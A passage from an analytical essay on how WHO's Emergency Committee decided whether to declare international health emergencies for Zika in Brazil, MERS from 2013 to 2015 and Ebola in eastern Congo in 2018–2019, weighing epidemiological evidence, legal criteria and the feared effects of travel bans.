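| Fontes and colleagues | Women infected at any stage | 3.6 times (1.7 to 7.6) |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Infection late in pregnancy appears less dangerous, so including late infections lowers the average. Fontes and colleagues also counted every baby whose head was well below average size. About 2% of healthy babies meet that definition, which raises the baseline and shrinks the ratio. Brady and colleagues counted only babies whose scans showed brain damage. When Fontes and colleagues looked at brain scans, they found abnormalities 22 times as often in the exposed children.

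By their estimate, Zika accounted for 72% of the microcephaly among exposed children, so more than a quarter of the exposed children with microcephaly would have had it anyway. Smaller studies elsewhere found a weaker effect, and one in Guadeloupe found no clear difference in brain and eye abnormalities between exposed and unexposed children.

### The second wave that did not come

Zika returned to north-east Brazil in early 2016, and health officials expected another surge of microcephaly later that year. Researchers including Christopher Dye of WHO had calculated that there would be 1,133 cases between May and December, but HealthDay's *Cases of Zika-Linked Birth Defects Dropped in Brazil in 2016* (2017) reported 83. Dye called this "a huge, huge discrepancy" in Spokane Public Radio's *Why Didn't Zika Cause a Surge in Microcephaly in 2016?* (2017).

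The distribution of cases across Brazil was just as odd. States in the north-east had initially reported up to 56.7 cases per 10,000 births, while other states had between 5.5 and 14.5. According to CIDRAP's *First Zika microcephaly wave in Brazil was outlier*, infections in the first, north-eastern wave led to 70.4% of the country's cases in 2015 and 2016.

NEJM Journal Watch summarises three possible explanations that Dye and colleagues offered for the missing cases. The first is that many patients counted as Zika cases in 2016 had another virus, most likely chikungunya, which might trigger Guillain-Barré syndrome without causing microcephaly. This fits well with the region's large chikungunya outbreak at the time and the second wave of Guillain-Barré.

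The second is that Zika's effect depended on another factor that was present in 2015 and gone in 2016. Brady and colleagues tested dengue, chikungunya, yellow fever vaccination, a cattle virus and poor water quality as contributing factors or as alternative causes. None explained the pattern better than Zika alone. But the team had only rough proxies for the cattle virus and water quality, and little reliable Zika data from the first wave.

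The third is that frightened women avoided pregnancy or ended it. Births in the north-east fell by 5% in 2016, according to *Association of past dengue fever epidemics with the risk of Zika microcephaly*, which is far too little to explain the absence of over 90% of the expected cases unless the fall was concentrated among the women at risk. Terminations are harder to rule out. The missing 1,050 cases are about 0.13% of the region's 800,000 births, so that many terminations would not have visibly changed the total. But Brazilian law did not permit abortion for microcephaly, and a thousand illegal terminations after a late scan seem unlikely.

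The forecast could also be too high for a simpler reason, which is that reporting changed. Before December 2015, doctors in Brazil did not have to report Zika, and few did. If the first wave was much larger than the records show, each reported case in 2015 represented far more infections than each reported case in 2016. A forecast that assumes steady reporting would then predict too many babies with birth defects. *Potential inconsistencies in Zika surveillance data and our understanding of risk during pregnancy* makes a similar projection for the state of Bahia and lists unchanged reporting among its assumptions.

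I think the most likely explanation is that Zika swept through the north-east in 2015, with most cases uncounted, and left too many people immune for a second wave of the same size. Better reporting and misdiagnosed chikungunya then made the 2016 wave look bigger than it was. Brady and colleagues suggest something similar, estimating that 94% of Brazil's 8.5 million infections occurred in the north-east. But they inferred that figure from the number of babies with microcephaly, so it isn't independent evidence of why microcephaly occurred there. Only blood surveys showing who had been infected could test the explanation properly, and Brady and colleagues called for them.

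### Ending the emergency

The Emergency Committee met for the fifth time on 18 November 2016 and advised that Zika was no longer a PHEIC. Chan ended the emergency that day. According to WHO's *Fifth meeting of the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), the emergency ended because research had demonstrated the link with microcephaly and Zika had become a long-term problem that needed a permanent programme with its own resources. Healio (2016) reported Heymann as saying that the emergency might have ended even sooner if the committee had not been concerned about the Olympics, held in Rio de Janeiro that August, and other events.

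Ending the PHEIC looked backwards to anyone who had taken it for a warning about Zika, since WHO had just proved that the danger was real. The virus was still spreading, summer was about to bring more mosquitoes to Brazil, and nobody could explain the shortage of cases in the north-east. Governments and donors might reasonably conclude from the decision that the worst was over. The committee worried about this too, according to CIDRAP's *WHO scales back Zika public health emergency*. Brazil kept its national emergency in force, which Heymann called appropriate.

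Heymann denied the charge, saying "there was no downgrading of this", according to FOX 35 Orlando's *U.N. agency lifts Zika emergency, prepares for long-term fight*. He argued that, if anything, making the work permanent had made it more important. Peter Salama, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, told reporters that "Zika is here to stay" and listed needs that would last for years, such as family planning and care for disabled children. WHO also carried the committee's existing recommendations into the new programme.

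WHO's first reason is consistent with the committee's advice in February, which was based on what was still unknown, but it is weaker than it sounds. The only reason Zika itself did not qualify as an emergency in February was that it seemed harmless. By November there was proof that it damaged babies, which gave it a stronger claim to be an emergency in its own right. By late October, 67 countries had reported local spread since 2015, and 27 of them had reported birth defects, Guillain-Barré or both.

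The second reason is better. A PHEIC, with its three-month recommendations, suits a sudden crisis more than decades of care. WHO has not applied this principle consistently, since its polio emergency was then in its third year. Still, by November countries knew what they were dealing with, and little of the remaining work depended on an emergency. The decision put money and attention at risk, and it relied on trust that the permanent programme could keep them. *Disease burden of congenital Zika virus syndrome in Brazil and its association with socioeconomic data* reports that cases in Brazil fell sharply from 2018, so ending the emergency early did no obvious harm, though WHO could not have counted on that decline.

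### Judging the alarm by cause and by scale

The committee was right about the suspected cause, but the scale was smaller than feared. The forecast for the north-east was more than thirteen times the actual number, and no other country had a wave comparable to Brazil's first. *Interplay between flaviviruses and the interferon response* reports that Colombia recorded 19,935 suspected infections in pregnant women, 157 of them associated with microcephaly. That rate, about 0.8%, is close to the French Polynesian estimate.

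The threat was real and serious, so this was not a false alarm. The overestimate was also hard to avoid. Suppose half the women in a region with 800,000 births a year catch Zika in the first three months of pregnancy. At the risk seen in French Polynesia, about 3,800 of their babies will have microcephaly. If only 2% catch it in those months, about 150 will. The number of infections therefore mattered far more than any remaining doubt about the cause. Nobody could predict that number in February 2016, because most infected people have no symptoms and a good count requires blood surveys after an outbreak ends.

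WHO's emergency declaration also came too late for most of the children Zika harmed in Brazil. Their mothers had caught the virus in the first wave, in 2015, mostly before anyone had reported an unusual number of babies with small heads.

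## Declining to declare while keeping watch: MERS, 2013–2015

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a lung infection that people catch from dromedary camels and pass to one another mainly in hospitals. Scientists identified the virus, a coronavirus related to the one that causes SARS, in 2012. It has killed more than a third of the people known to have had it. Unlike with Zika, WHO knew almost from the start that the virus was deadly, yet its Emergency Committee met ten times in just over two years and never advised declaring a PHEIC.

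### The ten meetings

In May 2013 Margaret Chan warned that MERS was "a threat to the entire world" (Occupational Health & Safety, 2015). The committee first met on 9 July and asked for more information. Eight days later it decided unanimously that MERS did not meet the conditions for a PHEIC. Chan accepted the decision but called the situation "serious and of great concern" (WHO, 2013). The committee still advised governments on tracing contacts, controlling infection in hospitals, travel and research, and asked them to report every case promptly.

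Governments reported more than 140 cases in April 2014, over four times as many as in March, according to *What needs to be done to control the spread*. At its fifth meeting, on 13 May, the committee was more concerned than before but found no evidence of sustained spread between people, as Occupational Health & Safety's *WHO Committee* reported. It advised against declaring a PHEIC and repeated its advice on hospitals, research and reporting. Reported cases then fell, with only two between 10 July and 20 August.

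At its ninth meeting, on 16 June 2015, the committee considered an outbreak in South Korea that had reached about 150 cases. It called the outbreak a "wakeup call" for all countries and again advised against declaring an emergency (WHO, 2015).

The committee held its tenth and last meeting on 2 September 2015. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, ECDC (2015), confirms this date, although WHO's *MERS-CoV IHR Emergency Committee* page dates the last meeting to July. Hospitals in Riyadh and Amman had new outbreaks, and pilgrims would soon return from the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, to countries with weak health systems. The members still did not advise declaring a PHEIC, but they expressed a "heightened sense of concern". They complained that progress was too slow and that information sharing "has fallen short of expectations", according to *WHO Statement On The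 10th Meeting Of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2015).

### Why most chains of infection ended quickly

The refusals rested mainly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If R is 0.6, ten patients infect six others on average, those six infect three or four more, and the chain soon dies out. Counting the first patient, the average length of a chain is:

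average cases per chain = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

An R of 0.6 therefore gives 2.5 cases per chain, an R of 0.8 gives 5, and an R of 0.95 gives 20. When R is close to 1, a small error in it changes the result a lot. At 1 or above the formula no longer applies, because some chains can keep growing until people change their behaviour or run out of others to infect.

The first good estimate of R came out four days before the committee first met. In *Interhuman transmissibility of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, Breban, Riou and Fontanet (2013) used 55 of the 64 cases then confirmed. It was not always clear who had infected whom, so they calculated R twice. The optimistic reading gave 0.60, and the pessimistic one gave 0.69, with a plausible range up to 0.92. They concluded that MERS did not yet have the potential to cause a pandemic.

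They also estimated R for SARS before it became a pandemic and got 0.80, with a plausible range from 0.54 to 1.13. That range overlaps heavily with the one for MERS, and SARS went on to spread around the world. An R below 1 in the first few dozen MERS cases was encouraging, but it could not rule out a pandemic.

In *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, Cauchemez, Fraser and colleagues (2014) calculated an R of 0.63 from clusters of cases reported by August 2013, which averaged 2.7 patients. But once doctors recognise MERS they isolate the patient and trace contacts, so this figure partly measures how well hospitals respond. The researchers therefore estimated uncontrolled spread from the first patient in each cluster, who had usually been ill for more than two weeks before anyone reported the cluster. For these patients, they estimated that R was between 0.8 and 1.3. The growth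 in cases and the genetics of the virus suggested that R could not be much above 1, but the data could not show whether MERS was already sustaining itself among people.

They also found that most cases were going unnoticed. They used the number of travellers who caught MERS in the Middle East to estimate that about 940 people there had fallen ill, when 111 cases were on record worldwide. Even if the true number was 290, the low end of their range, doctors had missed 62% of cases.

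Hidden cases made the virus look more widespread but less deadly. Of the patients found by routine surveillance, 74% died. About 20% died among those found because they had been in contact with a known patient, and this group was probably more typical. But people with mild symptoms might spread the virus unnoticed.

Later evidence favours the lower estimates of R. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* used genetic sequences from 2013 to 2015 to identify which cases belonged to the same chain of transmission, and estimated R at 0.57 (range 0.46 to 0.70).

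Saudi Arabia's case counts allow a rough check. In a finished chain, everyone except the first patient caught the virus from another person, so the share of cases that are secondary is approximately R. WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office (WHO EMRO, 2026) lists 990 secondary and 1,227 primary cases since 2012, which gives about 0.45. In 2014, the worst year, the share was 0.56. Both figures are probably a little low, because some people counted as primary cases may have caught the virus from an undiagnosed patient.

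### How one traveller caused 186 cases

On 4 May 2015 a 68-year-old businessman returned to South Korea from the Middle East. He fell ill a week later and visited four medical facilities before doctors diagnosed MERS on 20 May. By then he had been in contact with 742 people (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2015, *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak*). The outbreak reached 186 cases and 38 deaths, and the authorities quarantined 16,752 people (*Exploring the Determinants of Perceived Risk of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS)*).

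An R of 0.6 predicts an average chain of 2.5 cases, and this chain had about 74 times as many. An average that low is compatible with a rare large outbreak. If a hundred travellers each bring the virus to a new country, and ninety-nine infect nobody while the last starts an outbreak of 151 cases, there are 250 cases in 100 chains, or 2.5 per chain. A committee that looked only at the average could not tell this situation from one in which every traveller infects one or two people.

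MERS behaves much more like the first situation. In South Korea, about 80% of patients caught the virus in healthcare facilities from four superspreaders, according to an analysis cited in *Airflow as a Possible Transmission Route of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome*.

Epidemiologists measure this unevenness with a second number, k. The lower k is, the more the spread depends on a few people. Kucharski and Althaus (2015), in *The role of superspreading in Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV) transmission*, estimated k at 0.26 and R at 0.47. On those estimates, a single introduced case has a 0.04% chance of starting a cluster of 150 or more cases.

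| Introductions of the virus into people | Chance of at least one cluster of 150 or more |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 2,000 | 9.3% |

The chance rises slowly because most of the uncertainty is about the true values of R and k, which are the same for every introduction. If those values are low, even 2,000 introductions are fairly safe. Kucharski and Althaus conclude that a cluster the size of South Korea's "should not be unexpected", which overstates the chance, since their own figures put it below one in ten. Still, nobody should have called such a cluster impossible. Their data ended in August 2013, so the committee could have asked for this calculation nearly two years before the outbreak, although smaller data sets from that summer gave a much less clear sign of superspreading.

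Chowell, Abdirizak and colleagues (2015), in *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting*, traced the Korean outbreak one generation of patients at a time:

| Patients | Average number of people each infected |
|---|---|
| The first patient | 30 |
| Those the first patient infected | 4.1 |
| The next generation | 0.2 |
| The generation after that | 0.04 |

MERS spread very quickly until hospitals recognised it, and then transmission fell sharply. Nishiura (2016) estimates that R fell well below 1 from 13 June, three days before the committee met.

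### Whether the committee was right to refuse

The committee explained its June 2015 decision better than most. A joint WHO–South Korea mission had blamed the outbreak on doctors' unfamiliarity with MERS, weak infection control, crowded emergency rooms, patients' habit of visiting several hospitals, and the many relatives who stayed with them. The virus had not changed significantly and was not spreading steadily outside hospitals, and South Korea was now tracing and isolating contacts. So the outbreak came from a known virus spreading in unprepared hospitals, and the remedy was the one the committee had been recommending since 2013.

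This is a good argument about the virus, but it is less reassuring about hospitals, because many countries have crowded emergency rooms and doctors who have never seen MERS. The committee accepted this when it told all countries to be prepared, and in September it said that the virus had great potential to spread widely when it reached a new setting.

Deadliness counts for little unless a disease can also spread, so the high fatality rate of MERS is a weak argument against the refusals. WHO still seems to hold this view. In May 2026 it declared an emergency over Ebola but not over a deadly hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, note that the two outbreaks had similar early fatality rates but spread differently.

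Hidden cases were a stronger objection in 2013, when nobody could rule out a slow epidemic of mild infections. The objection weakened as surveillance improved. *Estimation of Severe Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Cases in the Middle East* puts severe cases up to January 2016 at about 3,300, or 2.3 times the number confirmed, compared with 11 times in the 2013 estimate. With a broader group of travellers, the same method gives about 1,400 severe cases, roughly the number laboratories had confirmed.

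The committee's other main defence was that it could give advice without declaring an emergency. Legally, this made little difference, since temporary recommendations would not have bound governments any more than the committee's "technical advice" did. *What needs to be done to control the spread* argues that each time the committee met and declined to declare an emergency, it reinforced the message that countries did not need to restrict travel, and that repeated assessments would allow WHO to act quickly if the situation changed.

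In January 2016 the public health specialists Daniel Lucey and Lawrence Gostin urged WHO to convene a committee on Zika, arguing that the meeting itself would attract attention, money and research. They cited MERS to show that convening a committee need not lead to a declaration (Medical Xpress, 2016). But MERS fits poorly with their claim about the benefits of meeting. After ten meetings, the MERS committee was still complaining that people did not understand the danger, that hospitals were not controlling infections and that scientists knew too little about how the virus spread.

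The record on reporting is especially poor. In July 2013 and again in May 2014, the committee asked governments to share information promptly, and in September 2015 it was still dissatisfied. A declaration might have embarrassed governments into doing more, or it might equally have made them more secretive by making it more damaging to admit to cases. Nobody can tell from the MERS record which would have happened, but advice without a declaration was not enough to get the data that the committee's own judgement depended on.

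Declining to declare an emergency also did not protect South Korea's economy. International visits in midsummer fell 41% from a year earlier, according to *Infectious disease and economics*, which puts the loss at $10 billion. *Airflow as a Possible Transmission Route of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome* cites $8.5 billion. A declaration could have made the damage worse, but fear kept tourists away even without one.

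The most justified complaint is that the committee explained its decision poorly. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read the statements from 66 committee meetings on nine events. They found that the MERS committee acknowledged a risk of international spread and implied that countries needed to work together. But the committee never said whether MERS met the only other requirement, that the event be "extraordinary". The omission is odd for a new virus, particularly as other committees treated the lack of knowledge about H1N1 and Zika as a reason to call those events extraordinary. The July 2013 statement explains the decision only by referring to "a risk-assessment approach".

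The difference in how quickly harm appears is a sensible reason to declare an emergency over Zika but not MERS, though the committee did not offer it. Zika's harm took months to appear, but people with MERS fall ill about five or six days after infection, on average, so if the virus had begun to spread more easily, the signs would have appeared within weeks. Waiting for better evidence was therefore much less dangerous with MERS, as long as hospitals tested for it and governments reported what they found.

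### Good judgement or good luck

ECDC's *Geographical distribution of confirmed cases of MERS-CoV by reporting country* (2026) lists 2,649 MERS cases and 960 deaths worldwide as of 3 August 2026. Saudi Arabia's annual count fell from 662 in 2014 to 17 in 2025. The country reported two cases in the first half of 2026, and reported cases are at their lowest level since 2014, according to ECDC's *MERS-CoV worldwide overview* (2026). The virus can still spread unexpectedly in hospitals. In May 2025 one patient in Riyadh infected six health workers, according to ESCMID's *Saudi Arabia reports rise in MERS-CoV cases ahead of religious travel peak* (2025).

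The committee therefore did not miss a pandemic by refusing to declare an emergency. It deserves some credit for its judgement, because its reason was also correct. It said that MERS was not spreading steadily between people, and a decade of case counts and genetic data supports this. But the ten refusals should not be counted as ten separate successes, because the committee was answering nearly the same question about the same virus each time. If it was right about R in July 2013, it was likely to be right on most of the later occasions too.

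Luck mattered more in South Korea. The outbreak ended because the country was rich, had plenty of laboratories and managed to quarantine almost 17,000 people. Without such measures, each case might have infected as many as 1.3 others on average, and the same businessman could have flown home to a country that could not trace 742 contacts.

The committee also met too late, 27 days after the first diagnosis, when the outbreak was already shrinking. The case for declaring was strongest in early June, when cases were multiplying, an infected traveller had gone to China, and it was less clear whether the hospitals or a change in the virus was causing the spread. Because its purpose is to keep watch, the committee should have been discussing the outbreak then, though it might still have decided to wait a week for the genetic results.

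It would have helped to say in advance what evidence would change the decision. Breban and colleagues had proposed such a threshold in 2013. They calculated that if the next patient to start a cluster infected eight or more people, there would be at least a 5% chance that R was above 1. South Korea's first patient infected about 30, so on a simple reading the threshold was met. But the calculation assumed that patients differ only by chance in how many people they infect. MERS depends heavily on superspreaders, so one patient who infects 30 people is fairly weak evidence about the average. The rule was also meant for the next patient, and after hundreds of introductions somebody was bound to infect eight or more.

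A better trigger would have been continued spread after hospitals responded. In South Korea the average number of people each patient infected fell from 4.1 to 0.2 from one generation of cases to the next. If it had stayed above 1 despite isolation and tracing, the committee's explanation would have been wrong, and it should have advised declaring at once. The same applies to a chain of several infections among people with no link to hospitals or camels, especially if it appeared in more than one place. ECDC noted in September 2015 that some patients had no known exposure to either and that nobody knew how they had caught the virus. A growing share of such patients would have been an early warning, but only if governments reported them fully.

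None of these triggers requires proof of a pandemic, which would come too late to be useful and is not part of the definition of a PHEIC. The committee may well have had similar triggers in mind, since in June 2015 it cited the lack of community spread and of genetic change. But it never said how much of either would be enough to justify a declaration, so governments and hospitals knew that MERS was not yet an emergency but did not know what to look out for.

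## Judging whether a declaration would help: Ebola in eastern Congo, 2018–2019

When Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in 2018, nobody doubted its cause or its danger. Scientists had known the virus since 1976, and it was killing about two in three of the people who caught it. WHO's advisers were unsure whether it would cross borders and whether declaring an emergency would help stop it. They advised against a PHEIC three times in eight months, then recommended one on 17 July 2019.

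Congo's health ministry reported the outbreak in North Kivu province on 1 August 2018, and cases soon appeared in neighbouring Ituri. Armed groups were fighting in the area, and many residents distrusted outsiders. The response relied on ring vaccination, in which health workers trace and vaccinate everyone who has been near a patient and everyone who has been near those people. This works badly if families hide their sick or vaccinators cannot travel safely.

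### The four meetings

| Meeting | Cases | Deaths | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 | 139 | No PHEIC "at this time" |
| 12 April 2019 | Not in the statement | Not in the statement | No PHEIC, because of "no added benefit" |
| 14 June 2019 | 2,108 | 1,411 | No PHEIC, though it met two of three criteria |
| 17 July 2019 | 2,522 | 1,698 | PHEIC |

The committee gave almost no reasons for not declaring an emergency in October, and did not say which part of the definition the outbreak failed to meet. According to WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018), it rated the risk of spread as very high in Congo and the surrounding region but low elsewhere, and warned that without a stronger response the situation would probably "deteriorate significantly". Devex's *No emergency declaration for Ebola, WHO says* reported that the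 members were optimistic about containing the outbreak within a "reasonable" time, which may have been the real reason.

By April, weekly new cases had been rising for about two months. In WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019), the committee expressed "deep concern" and asked for substantial extra money immediately, but saw "no added benefit" in declaring a PHEIC.

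In June infected members of a Congolese family crossed into Uganda, and two people died there. Preben Aavitsland, an epidemiologist, chaired that week's meeting in place of the usual chair, Robert Steffen. The committee agreed that the outbreak was extraordinary, and that it could spread internationally and had already done so in Uganda. But it found that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria, because formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response. WHO recorded that members had expressed "differing views". Aavitsland told reporters that the committee had agreed on the text collectively, without a vote.

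On 14 July doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of about two million people on the Rwandan border with an international airport. The patient had travelled by bus and motorbike from Beni, the centre of the outbreak, to a clinic that raised the alarm the day he arrived. He later died. On 17 July the committee advised declaring a PHEIC, and Tedros accepted. The reasons Steffen gave were the case in Goma, renewed intense transmission in Beni, the murder of two Ebola workers, the length of the outbreak, and the shortage of staff and money (Ravelo, 2019, *WHO declares global public health emergency in DRC Ebola outbreak*).

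The timing of the declaration is hard to explain by the size of the danger. WHO (2019) reported that weekly cases had risen until mid-May and had been lower since, though still substantial, and that there were no confirmed cases outside Congo on the day of the declaration. It would have been more natural to declare an emergency in April, when the outbreak was accelerating, or in June, when people had just died in a second country.

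### Whether the virus had to cross a border first

The simplest argument against declaring an emergency was that the outbreak had stayed inside Congo. The committee never said exactly that, but in October and April it treated spread to neighbouring countries as something that had not yet happened.

Gostin (2019) replied that the legal criteria require only a high risk of international spread, which had been "crystal clear for a long while". He had made the same objection on the day of the first refusal (O'Neill Institute, 2018). The Regulations' definition of a public health risk supports his reading. The committee had called the regional risk "very high" in October, so the outbreak met this part of the definition from the first meeting.

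After the deaths in Uganda, defenders of the refusals argued instead that the spread was too limited to matter to the rest of the world. Aavitsland said that this was "not a global emergency". Johan Giesecke, a Swedish epidemiologist, wrote an article in the Lancet in July, "The truth about PHEICs", for a group of experts who advise WHO on infectious hazards. He noted that ten months of constant border crossings had led to a single cluster in Uganda, confined to close relatives, according to the excerpt in KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation*. Even when the committee changed its advice, Steffen called the outbreak "a regional emergency and by no way a global threat", according to Healio's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC a global public health emergency* (2019).

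However, the definition requires a risk to "other States", and a risk to Uganda or Rwanda meets that requirement even if the threat does not reach Europe or America.

Giesecke's point is better as evidence about how likely the virus was to spread. Uganda had rehearsed its response in the border area in April, and the procedures worked when the family arrived. But money for such preparation was running out. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said in June that the four countries most at risk were $27 million short of the nearly $70 million they needed to prepare. The committee heard that WHO had already cut back some of this work. The good record of the first ten months was therefore a poor guide to the months that followed.

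### Whether a declaration would add anything

Aavitsland explained the "no added benefit" argument most fully, in WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019). Aavitsland said that a declaration only allows WHO to share information about an outbreak against the affected country's wishes and to issue temporary recommendations that countries "have to follow". Neither power was needed, because Congo and Uganda were already open about their cases and governments were already following WHO's advice. The recommendations are not in fact binding, but this strengthens the argument, since a declaration does even less than Aavitsland supposed.

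Giesecke and colleagues reached the same conclusion. They wrote that a declaration requires governments to share information, adjust their response plans if necessary and carry out the recommendations, and they saw "no clear benefit" in any of the three. They also worried that using the Regulations to attract attention and money could make them less effective later.

This is mostly right as a description of the law. Gostin wanted a declaration, but he and eleven co-authors acknowledged in a February Lancet article, *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (Gostin, Phelan and colleagues, 2019), that the Regulations "do not specify any surge in authority or financing". WHO had also mobilised without a PHEIC. It had put the outbreak in its most serious internal category, and the United Nations had activated its own system for scaling up aid, according to PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the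 Democratic Republic of the Congo*.

But the response was short of money, and the committee knew it. Aavitsland introduced the funding shortage as "perhaps our most important point". WHO needed $98 million for February to July and had received $43.6 million. When a reporter asked why the committee did not use a PHEIC to raise more, Aavitsland replied that this would be "a misuse of the instrument". That would be true if the outbreak did not otherwise qualify, but a declaration that is justified on other grounds can properly bring in money too, because the international response it calls for has to be paid for.

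Aavitsland also judged benefits and harms by different standards, counting only legal powers as benefits but including reactions to the word "emergency" among the harms. Those reactions, such as airlines cancelling flights and governments closing borders, are not legal effects of a PHEIC. If they count against declaring, the reactions of donors and diplomats should count in favour. Aavitsland concluded that there was "nothing to be gained" and "potentially a lot to lose", but had left out most of the possible gains.

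There was also a legal problem. The third criterion is that an event could "potentially" require a coordinated international response, but WHO's summary of the criteria in the June statement left out that word and said "requires". The committee then asked an even narrower question, whether formal temporary recommendations would improve the response already under way. Alexandra Phelan, a specialist in global health law and one of Gostin's co-authors, called the way the committee reached its conclusion "surprising", according to Newswise (2019).

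The narrower question can give perverse answers. By June, Congo, Uganda, WHO, UN peacekeepers and the World Bank were working on the outbreak, and the committee wanted other countries to do more. This was a coordinated international response, and a larger one was needed. The committee counted this activity against a declaration, which implies that the better organised a response is, the less the outbreak qualifies. The outbreak already required a coordinated international response in June, but the committee did not go back to the wording of the Regulations until July. WHO then restored "potentially" to its summary, and the members found that such a response was required and that "thus" the conditions were met.

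### Whether a declaration would close borders

The most serious reason for refusing to declare an emergency was the fear of travel and trade bans, which was based on experience. During the West African Ebola epidemic, 58 states restricted travel from the affected areas, according to Gostin and colleagues. Thomas Bollyky, who directs the global health programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the restrictions at a meeting on 18 July 2019, the day after the declaration. In the council's transcript, *Trade, Traffic, and the Future of the International Health Regulations*, he recalls that most other African countries banned trade and travel from the worst-affected ones. He said Australia and Canada refused visas, all but two commercial airlines cancelled their flights, and insurers would not pay for rescue services.

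Bans could have done great damage in eastern Congo and helped Ebola spread. About 15,000 people crossed from Goma into Rwanda every day, many of them to trade. WHO expected that if the border closed, people would cross where nobody was checking for Ebola, and that health workers and supplies would have more trouble getting through.

The Lancet's editorial *The politics of PHEIC* (2019) replied that these concerns were "valid but not inevitable". To make bans less likely, Gostin and colleagues proposed that WHO and the World Trade Organization publicly name governments that broke the rules, and that governments agree to binding arbitration. These are reasonable proposals, but naming governments had not prevented the bans of 2014, and nobody could have set up arbitration in time for this outbreak.

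David Fidler, an expert on international health law, objected on different grounds at the Council's meeting. The Regulations contain rules meant to stop governments from imposing unjustified bans. Fidler argued that refusing to declare for fear of bans suggests WHO has "no confidence" in those rules, which he called "a real black eye" for the Regulations. This is fair criticism of the system, but it does not show that the fear was mistaken. If the rules are weak, a Director-General still has to consider what governments are likely to do. Bollyky thought the committee had "a good basis" for expecting bans.

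A better objection is that the fear of bans applies to nearly every PHEIC, and most of all to the frightening diseases that most need one. In 2014, according to an Associated Press report (Medical Xpress, 2019), internal documents showed that WHO feared the economic and social effects of a declaration on the West African countries, and it declared only after nearly 1,000 people had died. If the risk of bans is enough to rule out a declaration, WHO should hardly ever declare an emergency. Otherwise someone has to estimate how likely the bans are, how much harm they would do, and how many governments would impose them even without a declaration because they are afraid of Ebola. The committee published no such estimate in June. In July it advised declaring, and told countries to expect "possible negative consequences" and to prevent them.

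Gostin and colleagues also warned of a less discussed danger, that armed groups might attack health workers to gain leverage once a PHEIC raised the profile of the response. They took this danger seriously but still wanted the committee to meet again and reconsider. The committee later counted the murder of two health workers as a reason for declaring, because it showed that responders needed more support. Violence could reasonably be a reason for or against declaring, and nobody had good evidence about whether a declaration would do more to protect responders or to endanger them.

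### Applying the definition or weighing the consequences

The dispute is partly about the committee's job. Eccleston-Turner, one of Gostin's co-authors in February, thinks the definition alone determines whether to declare an emergency, which would mean the committee should not have considered whether a declaration would help. Aavitsland and Giesecke thought it would be irresponsible to raise an alarm without considering that.

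The critics also argued from the effects they expected a declaration to have. The Lancet's editorial called the June decision "more political than technical" and said this was a mistake, but its own case was largely political. It argued that a PHEIC could build solidarity and help resolve conflict, and that a declaration "would have produced" the financial and political support Congo needed. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the medical charity Wellcome, made similar claims in *WHO under pressure over Ebola response*. Neither offered much evidence that a declaration reliably has these effects, and later events were less encouraging.

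Fidler thought both sides had harmed the Regulations. The committee had implied that the power to declare was useless and the rules on travel ineffective. The critics had called the process "contorted", "politicized" and "arbitrary", language harsh enough to make people doubt its legitimacy. Fidler did not think the July declaration repaired the damage, and found it "really hard to accept" that within one month a declaration had gained benefits it previously lacked and stopped threatening trade and travel. This casts doubt on the July decision as well as the June one, because if a declaration could do nothing in June, it is unclear what anyone expected from it in July. Fidler thought the declaration should have come earlier.

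A more charitable explanation is that the June decision was close. The members disagreed, and one patient in a city of two million can be enough to change the outcome. But while the case in Goma made the outbreak more dangerous, it did not remove the committee's stated reasons for refusing. It did not make temporary recommendations any more useful, and it probably made bans more likely, since Ebola had now reached a large city just across the border from Rwanda.

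Weighing the consequences is defensible, because the Director-General has discretion in practice and a declaration that makes an outbreak worse helps nobody. But the committee was wrong in June to present the result as a finding that the outbreak did not meet the criteria. It could have said that the outbreak met the definition but advised waiting, because it expected bans to do more harm than the declaration would do good. Donors would then have known that the experts thought the danger was real, and critics could have challenged the prediction about bans. Perhaps nobody said this because, on Eccleston-Turner's reading, it would have meant admitting that WHO was breaking its own rules.

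Committee members came to see having only two options, PHEIC or no PHEIC, as part of the problem. In February 2020 they supported discussions about an intermediate level of alert, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). An intermediate level would have suited an outbreak that the committee's chair called a regional emergency, but it would not have removed the dilemma, because governments can overreact to a lower alert too. In 2024 governments amended the Regulations to add a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency, but they added none below it.

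### What happened after the declaration

*Ebola funding increases as crisis worsens* (Chadwick and Ravelo, 2019) reported that within about a week of the declaration, the World Bank, the European Union and the United States' aid agency had all promised more money. The World Bank (2019) promised the most, up to $300 million, and said that its announcement followed the declaration. Ten days after the declaration, Tedros said that several countries had renewed their pledges, and spoke of "renewed commitment" in "the last couple of weeks", according to *WHO hails new DRC aid in fight against Ebola* (Medical Xpress, 2019).

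Donors had reasons to give besides the declaration. The case in Goma had frightened people, and a high-level meeting on Ebola had taken place two days before the declaration. Ryan had also said in June that Congo and its partners, including the World Bank, were working on a new response plan that would ask for a lot more money.

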